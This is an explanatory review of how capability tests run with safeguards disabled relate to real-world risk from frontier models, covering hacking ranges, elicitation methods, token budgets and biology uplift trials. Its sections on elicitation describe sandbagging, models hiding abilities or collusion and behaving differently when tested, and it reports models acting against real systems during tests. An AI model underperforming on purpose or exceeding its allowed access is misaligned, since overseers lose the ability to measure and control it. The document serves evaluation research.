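# How well capability evaluations under unrestricted conditions predict deployed risk from frontier models

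## What is measured, and what it is asked to predict

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through work with a pathogen. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run similar tests. Much of this testing happens under unrestricted conditions, meaning that testers switch off or reduce the model's refusals, filters and account limits, and usually supply tools and a large computing budget. Customers use the deployed configuration, which is the same model with its safeguards in place (refusal training, filters, monitoring, and rules about who may use it).

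A result from December 2026 shows the difficulty this creates. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network so far, in every completed run and without human help. A news article, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it warned that the results do not carry over to settings where those safeguards are on, including public deployment.

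Capability evaluations under unrestricted conditions test a different configuration from the public product, so even an impressive score doesn't directly show how dangerous that product is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, calls the difference between pre-release results and real-world outcomes the "evaluation gap".

### Capability, propensity and deployed risk

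Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how often it does it in given circumstances. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate tests for whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it tends to apply them harmfully. Models with the same capability can differ widely in propensity. A model that can write working attack code might write it for anyone who asks, or it might refuse nearly everyone. It might also attack a system that gets in the way of an ordinary task, even when no user is malicious.

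Deployed risk is the likelihood and size of harm once the model is in use, whether from people's misuse or the model's own actions. It depends on capability, propensity, and many factors outside the model.

Shevlane and colleagues offered a rule of thumb for basing decisions on capability results: a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. The rule relies mainly on capability tests because it assumes the worst case for everything else. That makes it a sensible precaution but a poor forecast. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, completing a task is little evidence of when a system will attempt such a thing, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the conditions of its deployment would allow the consequences.

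Capability tests are meant to measure a model's capability ceiling, the most it can do on a kind of task when given everything that could help it. The best score is only a lower bound on that ceiling, because a model that failed might have passed with more time or a better prompt. Testers cannot tell how far the ceiling is above that score.

### Two kinds of test, and how testers score them

Most of the evidence comes from hacking, where a computer can check the result. The simpler format is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), an isolated exercise in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. Testers run each task several times and report the share of successful attempts at each level of difficulty. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model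 succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The same successes can also be used to score a model by task length. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts that length at 16 minutes for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then the method was nearing its limit, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. It did so even though AISI had deliberately limited it to a small budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

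A cyber range, the more demanding format, is a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps to reach an objective. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The range yields two scores: the number of runs that reach the end and the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

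*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI built ranges because CTF tasks lack realism and complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. Irregular, an AI security company, based its *CyScenarioBench* test on a related observation that models often do well at separate tasks but fail to sequence them or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. But this failure seems to mean that they overestimate it, since a model that can do every task but cannot combine them is less dangerous than its score suggests.

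As of July 2026, AISI described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The attacker also starts with access to the network. Zero Energy is harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in, but it too has no active defenders.

Partial scores also need careful interpretation. In April, Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The failure therefore showed very little about its skill with industrial equipment.

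Three successes in ten may sound like a model that mostly fails. For an attacker who can try again, it is close to certain success. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.028 ≈ 0.97

That is a 97% chance of at least one success, and seven attempts already bring it above 90%.

The calculation assumes that the 30% success rate is accurate and that attempts are independent. The 30% comes from ten runs, and a standard 95% confidence interval around three successes in ten stretches from about 7% to about 65%. At 7% per attempt, ten attempts succeed only about half the time. The independence assumption is even weaker. If the model could always breach three networks in ten and never the other seven, ten attempts on one network would still have only a 30% chance of success. A live defender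 who notices the first failed attempt may also stop the next nine, an effect that a range without alert penalties cannot show. The 97% may be more accurate for a criminal who does not care which company he robs, because he can spread his attempts over many targets.

### Why testers remove the safeguards, and the case for reporting both results

Safeguards may fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a large competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in production. If determined users can get past a model's refusals, the relevant fact is what the model can do without them.

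Attackers may also bypass the safeguards entirely. An intruder or insider could steal the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, and run it without a filter. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and do the same.

The remaining reason is that a model that declines a task and a model that cannot do it both score zero. Testers therefore prefer a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing, though a model with that label may still refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the models Meta tested "without guardrails" for cybersecurity still refused some requests.

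Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed that developers report results both before and after safeguards. A result from before estimates what someone could do after a successful jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusals), after misusing a service that lets customers train the model further, or after a theft. A result from after estimates what someone could do with the product as sold. Either alone can mislead, and the combination points to different decisions:

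| Ability before safeguards | Refusals after safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Strong | Minimal risk, probably even with open weights |
| Not dangerous | Weak | Release may be safe; the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous | Strong | Release may be safe through a controlled service; the company must protect the weights |
| Dangerous | Weak | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

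Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models of the time. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To measure refusals, they used 39 open-ended questions that read like dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on ability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the requests and o1 with only 10–15%. If the danger line is 60% accuracy, o1 might be safe behind a controlled service, but GPT-4o is not. If the line is 80%, all four models look releasable. Bowen and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, which is appropriate because 39 questions are few and no amount of harm has been linked to a 60% score on the chemistry questions.

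A developer needs only one sound argument that a release is safe, either that the model cannot do the harmful thing (an inability argument) or that its safeguards hold. Once one argument succeeds, testing the other can reasonably seem redundant. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second result still helps with planning, because current refusal rates bear on future, stronger models. Their caveats provide another reason to run both tests. No test recovers a model's full ability, so an inability argument may be wrong, in which case only the safeguards would prevent harm.

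A drawback of the proposal is that a helpful-only model made specially for testing is one more dangerous thing to guard. Bowen and colleagues suggest disclosing results confidentially to government institutes when they are too sensitive to publish. They found that outside evaluators at the time mostly saw models with the safeguards on. AISI's work on Zero Energy shows that some evaluators now get models with the safeguards off.

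Testing the safeguarded product is also complicated. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks based on known software vulnerabilities, starts from the problem that a defender and an attacker may send the same request, such as one for code that demonstrates a flaw. A high refusal rate on such requests may mean that the product blocks attackers, or only that it is of little use to defenders.

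### From a test result to a claim about risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, breaks the inference from evaluation results to deployed risk into four steps. The developer first chooses a risk metric, the quantity that matters in deployment. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier pieces of it. Next, it tries to get the model's best performance on the proxy, a step called elicitation. Finally, it extrapolates from the proxy score to a limit on the risk metric.

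Redwood Research illustrates this with an AI system that writes code for a company and might plant backdoors (hidden flaws that let someone in later). The metric is proportional to the number of backdoors over the whole deployment. The proxy is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past monitoring. A red team (people playing the adversary) prompts the model to attempt the most promising attacks. Evaluators then use statistics and game theory to turn the results into a deliberately pessimistic estimate for the real deployment.

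Each step can fail in a different way. The metric may leave out the harm that matters. For example, a count of backdoors doesn't measure whether a model leaks the company's secrets. Shevlane and colleagues list unknown routes to harm among the basic limits of evaluation, and care in the later steps can't make up for a metric that missed one.

The proxy may be easier than the real task, such as attacking a network that has no defenders, or it may be too tidy. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, and that benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work. For these reasons, a model can score well on the proxy but do badly at the real task.

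Elicitation fails when the model does worse in the test than it would in use. The model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might keep some aversion to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training, or imitate what a human would do when a more unusual strategy would work better. The red team can also be too weak. Redwood Research's test compares its labour and skill with those of the people who would use the model. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists they stand in for, but not the whole community of people who tinker with open models.

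Deployments change as training methods and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) improve, but extrapolation assumes that the deployment stays the same. Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests at intervals. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still react. It helps much less once the weights are public.

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model will do on the risk metric. Bengio and colleagues write that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. Both are right, because the first describes the aim of an evaluation and the second describes what testers actually get. To treat the result as an upper bound, a developer must argue that the elicitation was good enough and that the proxy was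 no harder than the real task. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is and an undefended test network makes it look more dangerous, but nobody has shown that these errors cancel out.

### What lies between ability and harm

Even if a test correctly shows that a model can do something harmful, whether harm occurs depends on other conditions. Someone who would misuse the model must first get access, which is trivial for a public product and harder when the developer serves only approved customers. The safeguards must fail, or the user must find a request that seems innocent. The user must also want to cause harm and be competent enough to direct the model and act on its output. If the danger is the model acting on its own, its propensity to cause harm matters instead of the user's intent. The outcome also depends on the target's defences. After its April tests, AISI said it could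 not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the actor's means of reaching it, made up of money, expertise, materials, infrastructure and staff. AI adds some rungs but not others; a model may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply centrifuges. The same model can therefore matter a great deal to an organisation one rung short of the gate, while a novice with no laboratory remains far below it and a state that has already reached it gains little.

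Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. CSIS takes the idea from NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US standards agency. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a procedure for estimating it. For each attack scenario, such as ransomware against a smaller business, the modellers estimate a baseline risk assuming attackers make no significant use of AI, then estimate the risk again assuming full use of AI. The marginal risk is the difference between the two estimates.

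How much risk a new model adds depends heavily on the baseline. The same model may add a lot compared with a world without AI and almost nothing compared with a rival's model from last month. The second comparison is the natural one for a company deciding whether to release, but ten releases in a row can each add a little, and the total can be large even though no single release looked like the cause.

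### Three things a test might predict

People often mean different things when they say a test does or doesn't predict risk. The prediction may be that a harm is possible, that a new model is more dangerous than the last, or that a certain amount of harm will occur.

A single success is strong evidence that a model has a capability. Zero Energy established that a model can get through a fairly well secured network with no human help and no planted route, at least when nobody is watching. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. Bengio and colleagues say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. For example, Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower" in April, but by May a later version of the same model had solved it in 3 out of 10 attempts.

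A range can be less realistic when it is used to compare models, because its flaws apply to every model tested. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its two successors always did, which is strong evidence of a jump in ability even if the range is easier to attack than a real company. The models must have the same token budget, which is why AISI accepts a cap that it knows understates the best models. The test must also be hard enough to separate the best models, since two that score near 100% cannot be ranked. Ranking models by ability also ranks them by deployed risk only if access and safeguards stay the same, because a stronger model with much tighter controls could well be safer to release.

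The amount of harm is by far the hardest to predict. It depends on how many people try, how many targets they attack, how often they succeed and how much each success harms the victim. A range gives at best a rough estimate of how often they succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link from evaluation results to real-world harm as an unsolved problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that understanding risk in practice requires examining real deployments. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

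Evidence from after a release affects some of these predictions more than others. A year without AI-run break-ins would count against a forecast of many, but would barely weaken the claim that one is possible. A single serious break-in would show that one is possible, but would change little about how many to expect.

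## How evaluators look for the limit of a model's ability

A model rarely shows everything it can do the first time it is given a task. It may refuse, misread the instructions, lack a tool it needs or run out of time. Elicitation means removing these obstacles, and it can change a result as much as switching to a new model would. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) compares the gains found in research to those from using five to twenty times as much training compute (the computation used to make a model).

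How hard testers should push a model depends on which malicious users the test is meant to represent. AISI points out that these users differ in their skill at elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can pay for. A test that represents an amateur needs much less elicitation than one that represents a state's hacking unit.

### What testers can change

Refusals are usually the easiest obstacle to remove. A developer can train a helpful-only model and use it in many different tests, but then has to guard that model. Switching off safeguards also removes refusals, as in AISI's Zero Energy tests.

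Prompting requires little besides labour. Testers reword instructions that a model has misunderstood, ask it to plan before acting, or have it break the job into parts. But a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

Tools and supporting software can matter far more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Then a project called Naptime built better software around the model without retraining it, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

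Such software takes skilled engineers to build, and giving a model powerful tools is risky. AISI gave models internet access in some hacking tests because a real attacker would have it, but tightened the controls after models in a few runs acted against real systems (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Testers can also let the model try again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and allowed up to 999 submissions in each run. The share of runs that reached a right answer was higher than with the first submission alone, by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told after each submission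 whether it was right gained 25 points from resubmitting, compared with 9 for models that were not told.

That way of scoring is generous because a run counted as a success if any submission was right, even if the model could not identify which one. This seems fair for hacking, because an intruder can tell whether an attempt worked. But the score greatly overstates the model's help to someone who has a dozen candidate answers to a laboratory question and no way to check them.

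Evaluators can use a fixed computing budget for one long run or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget across ten separate runs, the average score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 0.50 to 0.78, while scores on FrontierMath barely changed. The newest models gained least from restarting, and a few did better on FrontierMath with one long run.

Training a model on the dangerous task itself is the most thorough method. It can remove habits that survive prompting, including deliberate underperformance, and can teach skills the model lacked. It also takes the most work, because someone must supply worked examples or a reliable way to grade attempts, and it produces a model trained to be good at something harmful. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them, since outsiders could do the same afterwards.

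### Rules for a fair search

These adjustments can also make a score too high. A tester who rewrites the prompt until a model passes a particular set of tasks may have found a prompt that works only on those tasks.

AISI's protocol is a checklist that its Science of Evaluations team wrote to make experiments comparable across the institute. Some steps are standard experimental practice, such as choosing a baseline, settling on a type of analysis, running a pilot, and keeping test material out of the material used for tuning. Researchers also record which techniques worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The rest is craft, such as fixing glaring failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying the prompting techniques that might help before concluding that the model can't do the task. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this craft as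 norms that are still changing. A careful team can follow the checklist and still run out of ideas before it reaches the model's limit.

International guidance from July 2026 puts numbers on some of this. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the United States and the European Union. Borrowing from AISI's protocol, it recommends that evaluators divide their tasks into three separate sets:

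- two to five tasks to explore by hand;
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

According to NAAIMES, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning on the tasks used for the final score. It also recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, and which settings they tried and dropped.

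The split is easy to apply to thousands of exam questions but much harder to apply to hacking tasks. AISI's suite of CTFs has 71 tasks in the data McFadyen and colleagues used, so a final set of 20–30% would contain only 14 to 21. A cyber range is a single task, so it can't be split. NAAIMES excludes tests of AI agents from its scope but notes that many of the same practices apply to them.

### METR's guidelines and the safety margin

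In 2024, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, addressed the related problem of how to decide when testers have done enough. In its guidelines, METR told testers to sort a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them.

Some failures are spurious, such as when the model refuses a task, the software cuts off its instructions, or the model gives up with most of its budget unused. A little more work would fix these, so testers should repair them or count the run as a success. Other failures look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to overcome these on a set of practice tasks but not correct them in the final test. METR also recognised trade-offs, where fixing a failure on one task harms performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step avoids mistakes but may run out of budget. Testers could either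 repair such failures or try to reduce them on the practice tasks and accept what remained.

At the end of an evaluation, the testers were to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under these rules and presented them as reasoned guesses.

It also proposed a safety margin, because someone may find a better method after the test. The developer may improve the model before the next evaluation, or a thief may improve a stolen copy. The margin is an allowance for that improvement, added to the measured result. If *s* is the measured score, *m* the margin and *T* the level at which the model becomes dangerous, the developer needs

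s + m < T

The hard part is choosing *m*. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's later training had raised the model's success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Together these raised the success rate by another 8 percentage points, but that gain could have been due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

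In those experiments, scores levelled off by 500,000 tokens. By 2026, AISI was giving models 200 times as many tokens on its ranges and they were still making progress, so a margin based on the 2024 results would have been far too small.

### What a larger budget reveals

In April 2026, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on its 32-step range, The Last Ones. Average progress kept rising across the budgets tested, and AISI expected Mythos Preview, the best performer, to keep improving above 100 million tokens. No model finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

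McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on the range and found that three were still improving at the cap. To decide this they compared the score at the full budget *B* with the score at half of it:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀2

Here *y* is the score and *g* is the rate of improvement, in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The evaluators treated a rate below 1 as levelling off. A model that completed an average of 60% of the steps at 50 million tokens and 63% at 100 million would have a rate of about 10, so it would still be improving.

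Most of the models tested kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but the oldest and the newest levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached its limit. The newest, a later checkpoint (a saved version from further along in development) of Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high average that still fell short of all 32 steps. With only five runs per model, some of this may be chance.

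Isolated hacking tasks follow a similar pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over about 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens.

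At the 50-million cap, the average run cost AISI around $10, and every run cost less than $60. At the average cost, five runs at each of 71 tasks would come to about $3,550, which almost any institute and many criminals can afford.

An attacker probably cares less about what a model can do at its best than about what a successful attack costs. Irregular measures this as cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. With small token budgets, cost per success is high because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, successful runs cost substantially less with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Because newer models can lower the cost, an attack that is too expensive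 for a small gang this year may be affordable next year.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. Across the past year's models, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI keeps the smaller cap because without it the newest models succeed too often for the calculation to work.

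More computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the usual budget added 0.3 points. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every period it examined, although the largest useful budget grew over time. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

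McFadyen and colleagues cite 2026 publications from the developers Meta and Anthropic among the evidence that larger budgets raise scores. AISI says that leading providers are adopting better ways of testing and reporting on AI agents.

When a test stops at a fixed token budget, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability, whether or not the score was still rising. If the score had levelled off, more tokens would probably have made little difference with the same software and rules, but the testers still don't know how the model would have scored with different software.

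Failures on the longest tasks are the least informative because a token cap cuts those tasks off first. AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, so an hour's work needs millions of tokens and a week's work needs billions. The longest tasks are also often the ones that matter most for a serious attack. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether there is a point beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks.

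### Whether failure can ever show inability

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A failed run rules out only one combination of prompt, tools, budget and training, and testers can't try every combination. A model might also pick up a missing skill while working on a problem, so even failure at the component parts of a task doesn't prove that it can't do the whole task. They conclude that current methods cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

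Evaluators can sometimes soundly conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed to show it, even though the failure isn't strict proof. Nobody has tried every prompt on GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, yet people don't worry that it will take over a company network. Evaluators need to work out which failures justify such a conclusion.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. Testers then only have to find everything that attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could do. Testers may have advantages over attackers, such as a helpful-only model or the ability to train it further. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and they may not be enough against a government. They also don't help when the danger is the model acting on its own, because it may have abilities that no human has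 managed to bring out.

For that harder case, Redwood Research argues that a developer can defend an upper bound by listing the ways a model might do worse in the test than in use, then ruling out each one. Helpful-only training should deal with any habit that also shows up during the training. For example, if the training includes some harmful tasks, an aversion to harmful tasks will show up and the training can remove it.

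Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model might underperform only on the few tasks that matter most. The developer can argue that this is unlikely if the model seems unable to come up with the strategy, if its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and if it doesn't fail easy tasks while passing difficult ones. Sandbagging on a few tasks also leaves noticeable gaps in the model's performance, and if it extends to many tasks, the developer will probably remove it while training the model to be more useful.

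When those arguments are too weak, the developer can train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. If the model would hold back on both sets, training that rewards full effort on the first set should stop it from holding back on either.

The analysis describes how training can fail to reveal a hidden ability. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model is hiding only its ability to collude with other AI systems, and the collusion task is in the test set, training on the first five may not stop it from hiding that ability. Training also requires people who can recognise or demonstrate good performance, which is difficult when the model's best strategy is one that no human would think of. Developers can test whether training recovers abilities in models built to hide them, but only for abilities they already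 know about.

One of the analysis's supporting arguments, that models of its time were barely capable of targeted sandbagging, is also weaker now. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that a model may underperform without saying so. Developers can no longer dismiss this possibility by arguing that models aren't capable enough, particularly if a model can recognise that it is being tested.

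Even when a model isn't deliberately underperforming, it can score poorly because the test is badly equipped. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% because it lacked the software that later raised its score to 71%, not because it was holding back. A convincing bound therefore also needs Redwood Research's comparison between the testers and the people they stand in for. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers to state and defend such assumptions. They list adequate elicitation among the core assumptions, and they think many of these can't currently be justified well.

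A limited upper bound on a model's ability seems defensible, but the developer would have to state whom it covers, what budget those people have and how long the conclusion should hold, and the weights would have to stay secure. The case for a bound is strongest when the model fails even the easier parts of a task, more spending no longer improves its performance, and training on similar tasks hasn't helped. The case is weak when the model completes most of the steps and is still improving when the evaluation reaches the end of its budget.

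## Biology: test scores against a laboratory trial

In the hacking tests, the model does the work itself, but a language model can't grow cells. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen with its help would have to ask the right questions, recognise bad answers and then do the lab work by hand. Misuse risk therefore depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with the other means available, usually the internet. Researchers measure uplift by giving models to one group and withholding them from another.

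### What developers concluded from written tests

Early comparisons of this kind found little evidence that access to a model helped. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, small enough to be due to chance. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

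By 2025 models scored so much higher that these results looked out of date. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI wrote that year that several of its biology tests showed its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, partly because its small trials had found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

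In a 2026 post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial that followed, writes that companies had used model scores below the experts' to help rule out danger. By his account, they could no longer do this once models outscored the experts, but nobody knew whether a novice could use a model's knowledge to do laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use the internet alone. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group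 they were in.

Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and almost no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off, as in unrestricted testing. But nobody tuned prompts or built special software for the participants, so the trial measured what ordinary novices got out of the models, which may be far below the most the models can do.

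There were five tasks. Three of them formed a core sequence that stands in for making a virus from its genetic code, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
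|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so on this evidence alone, models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

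Models showed the clearest sign of helping in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. People with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates had a p-value of 0.059, just missing the usual cut-off of 0.05, even on a one-sided test, which is more lenient because it looks only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and that difference did pass the cut-off. However, this analysis leaves out people who gave up, and they may have done so because the work was going badly.

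The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step is also counted at every earlier one. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely.

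People who used the models more did not clearly do better. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, but neither tokens per session nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at cell culture. By contrast, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes internal studies in which novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed.

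Neither finding shows what effect extra use has, because participants chose how much to ask. Some probably asked more because they were diligent, and others because their cells kept dying.

The main result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) in advance for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

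After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### The same generation of models at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, published their study in the same month and found much more uplift. Their 57 novices used many of the same models as Active Site's participants, but did every task on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one longer coding or design task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

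Across eight sets of tasks, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high, which is still a large gain.

The study also shows that people using a model can score much lower than the model does alone. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and human experts 33%, but novices using models scored only 25%. A reader who saw only the first two scores would expect novices using models to outscore the experts.

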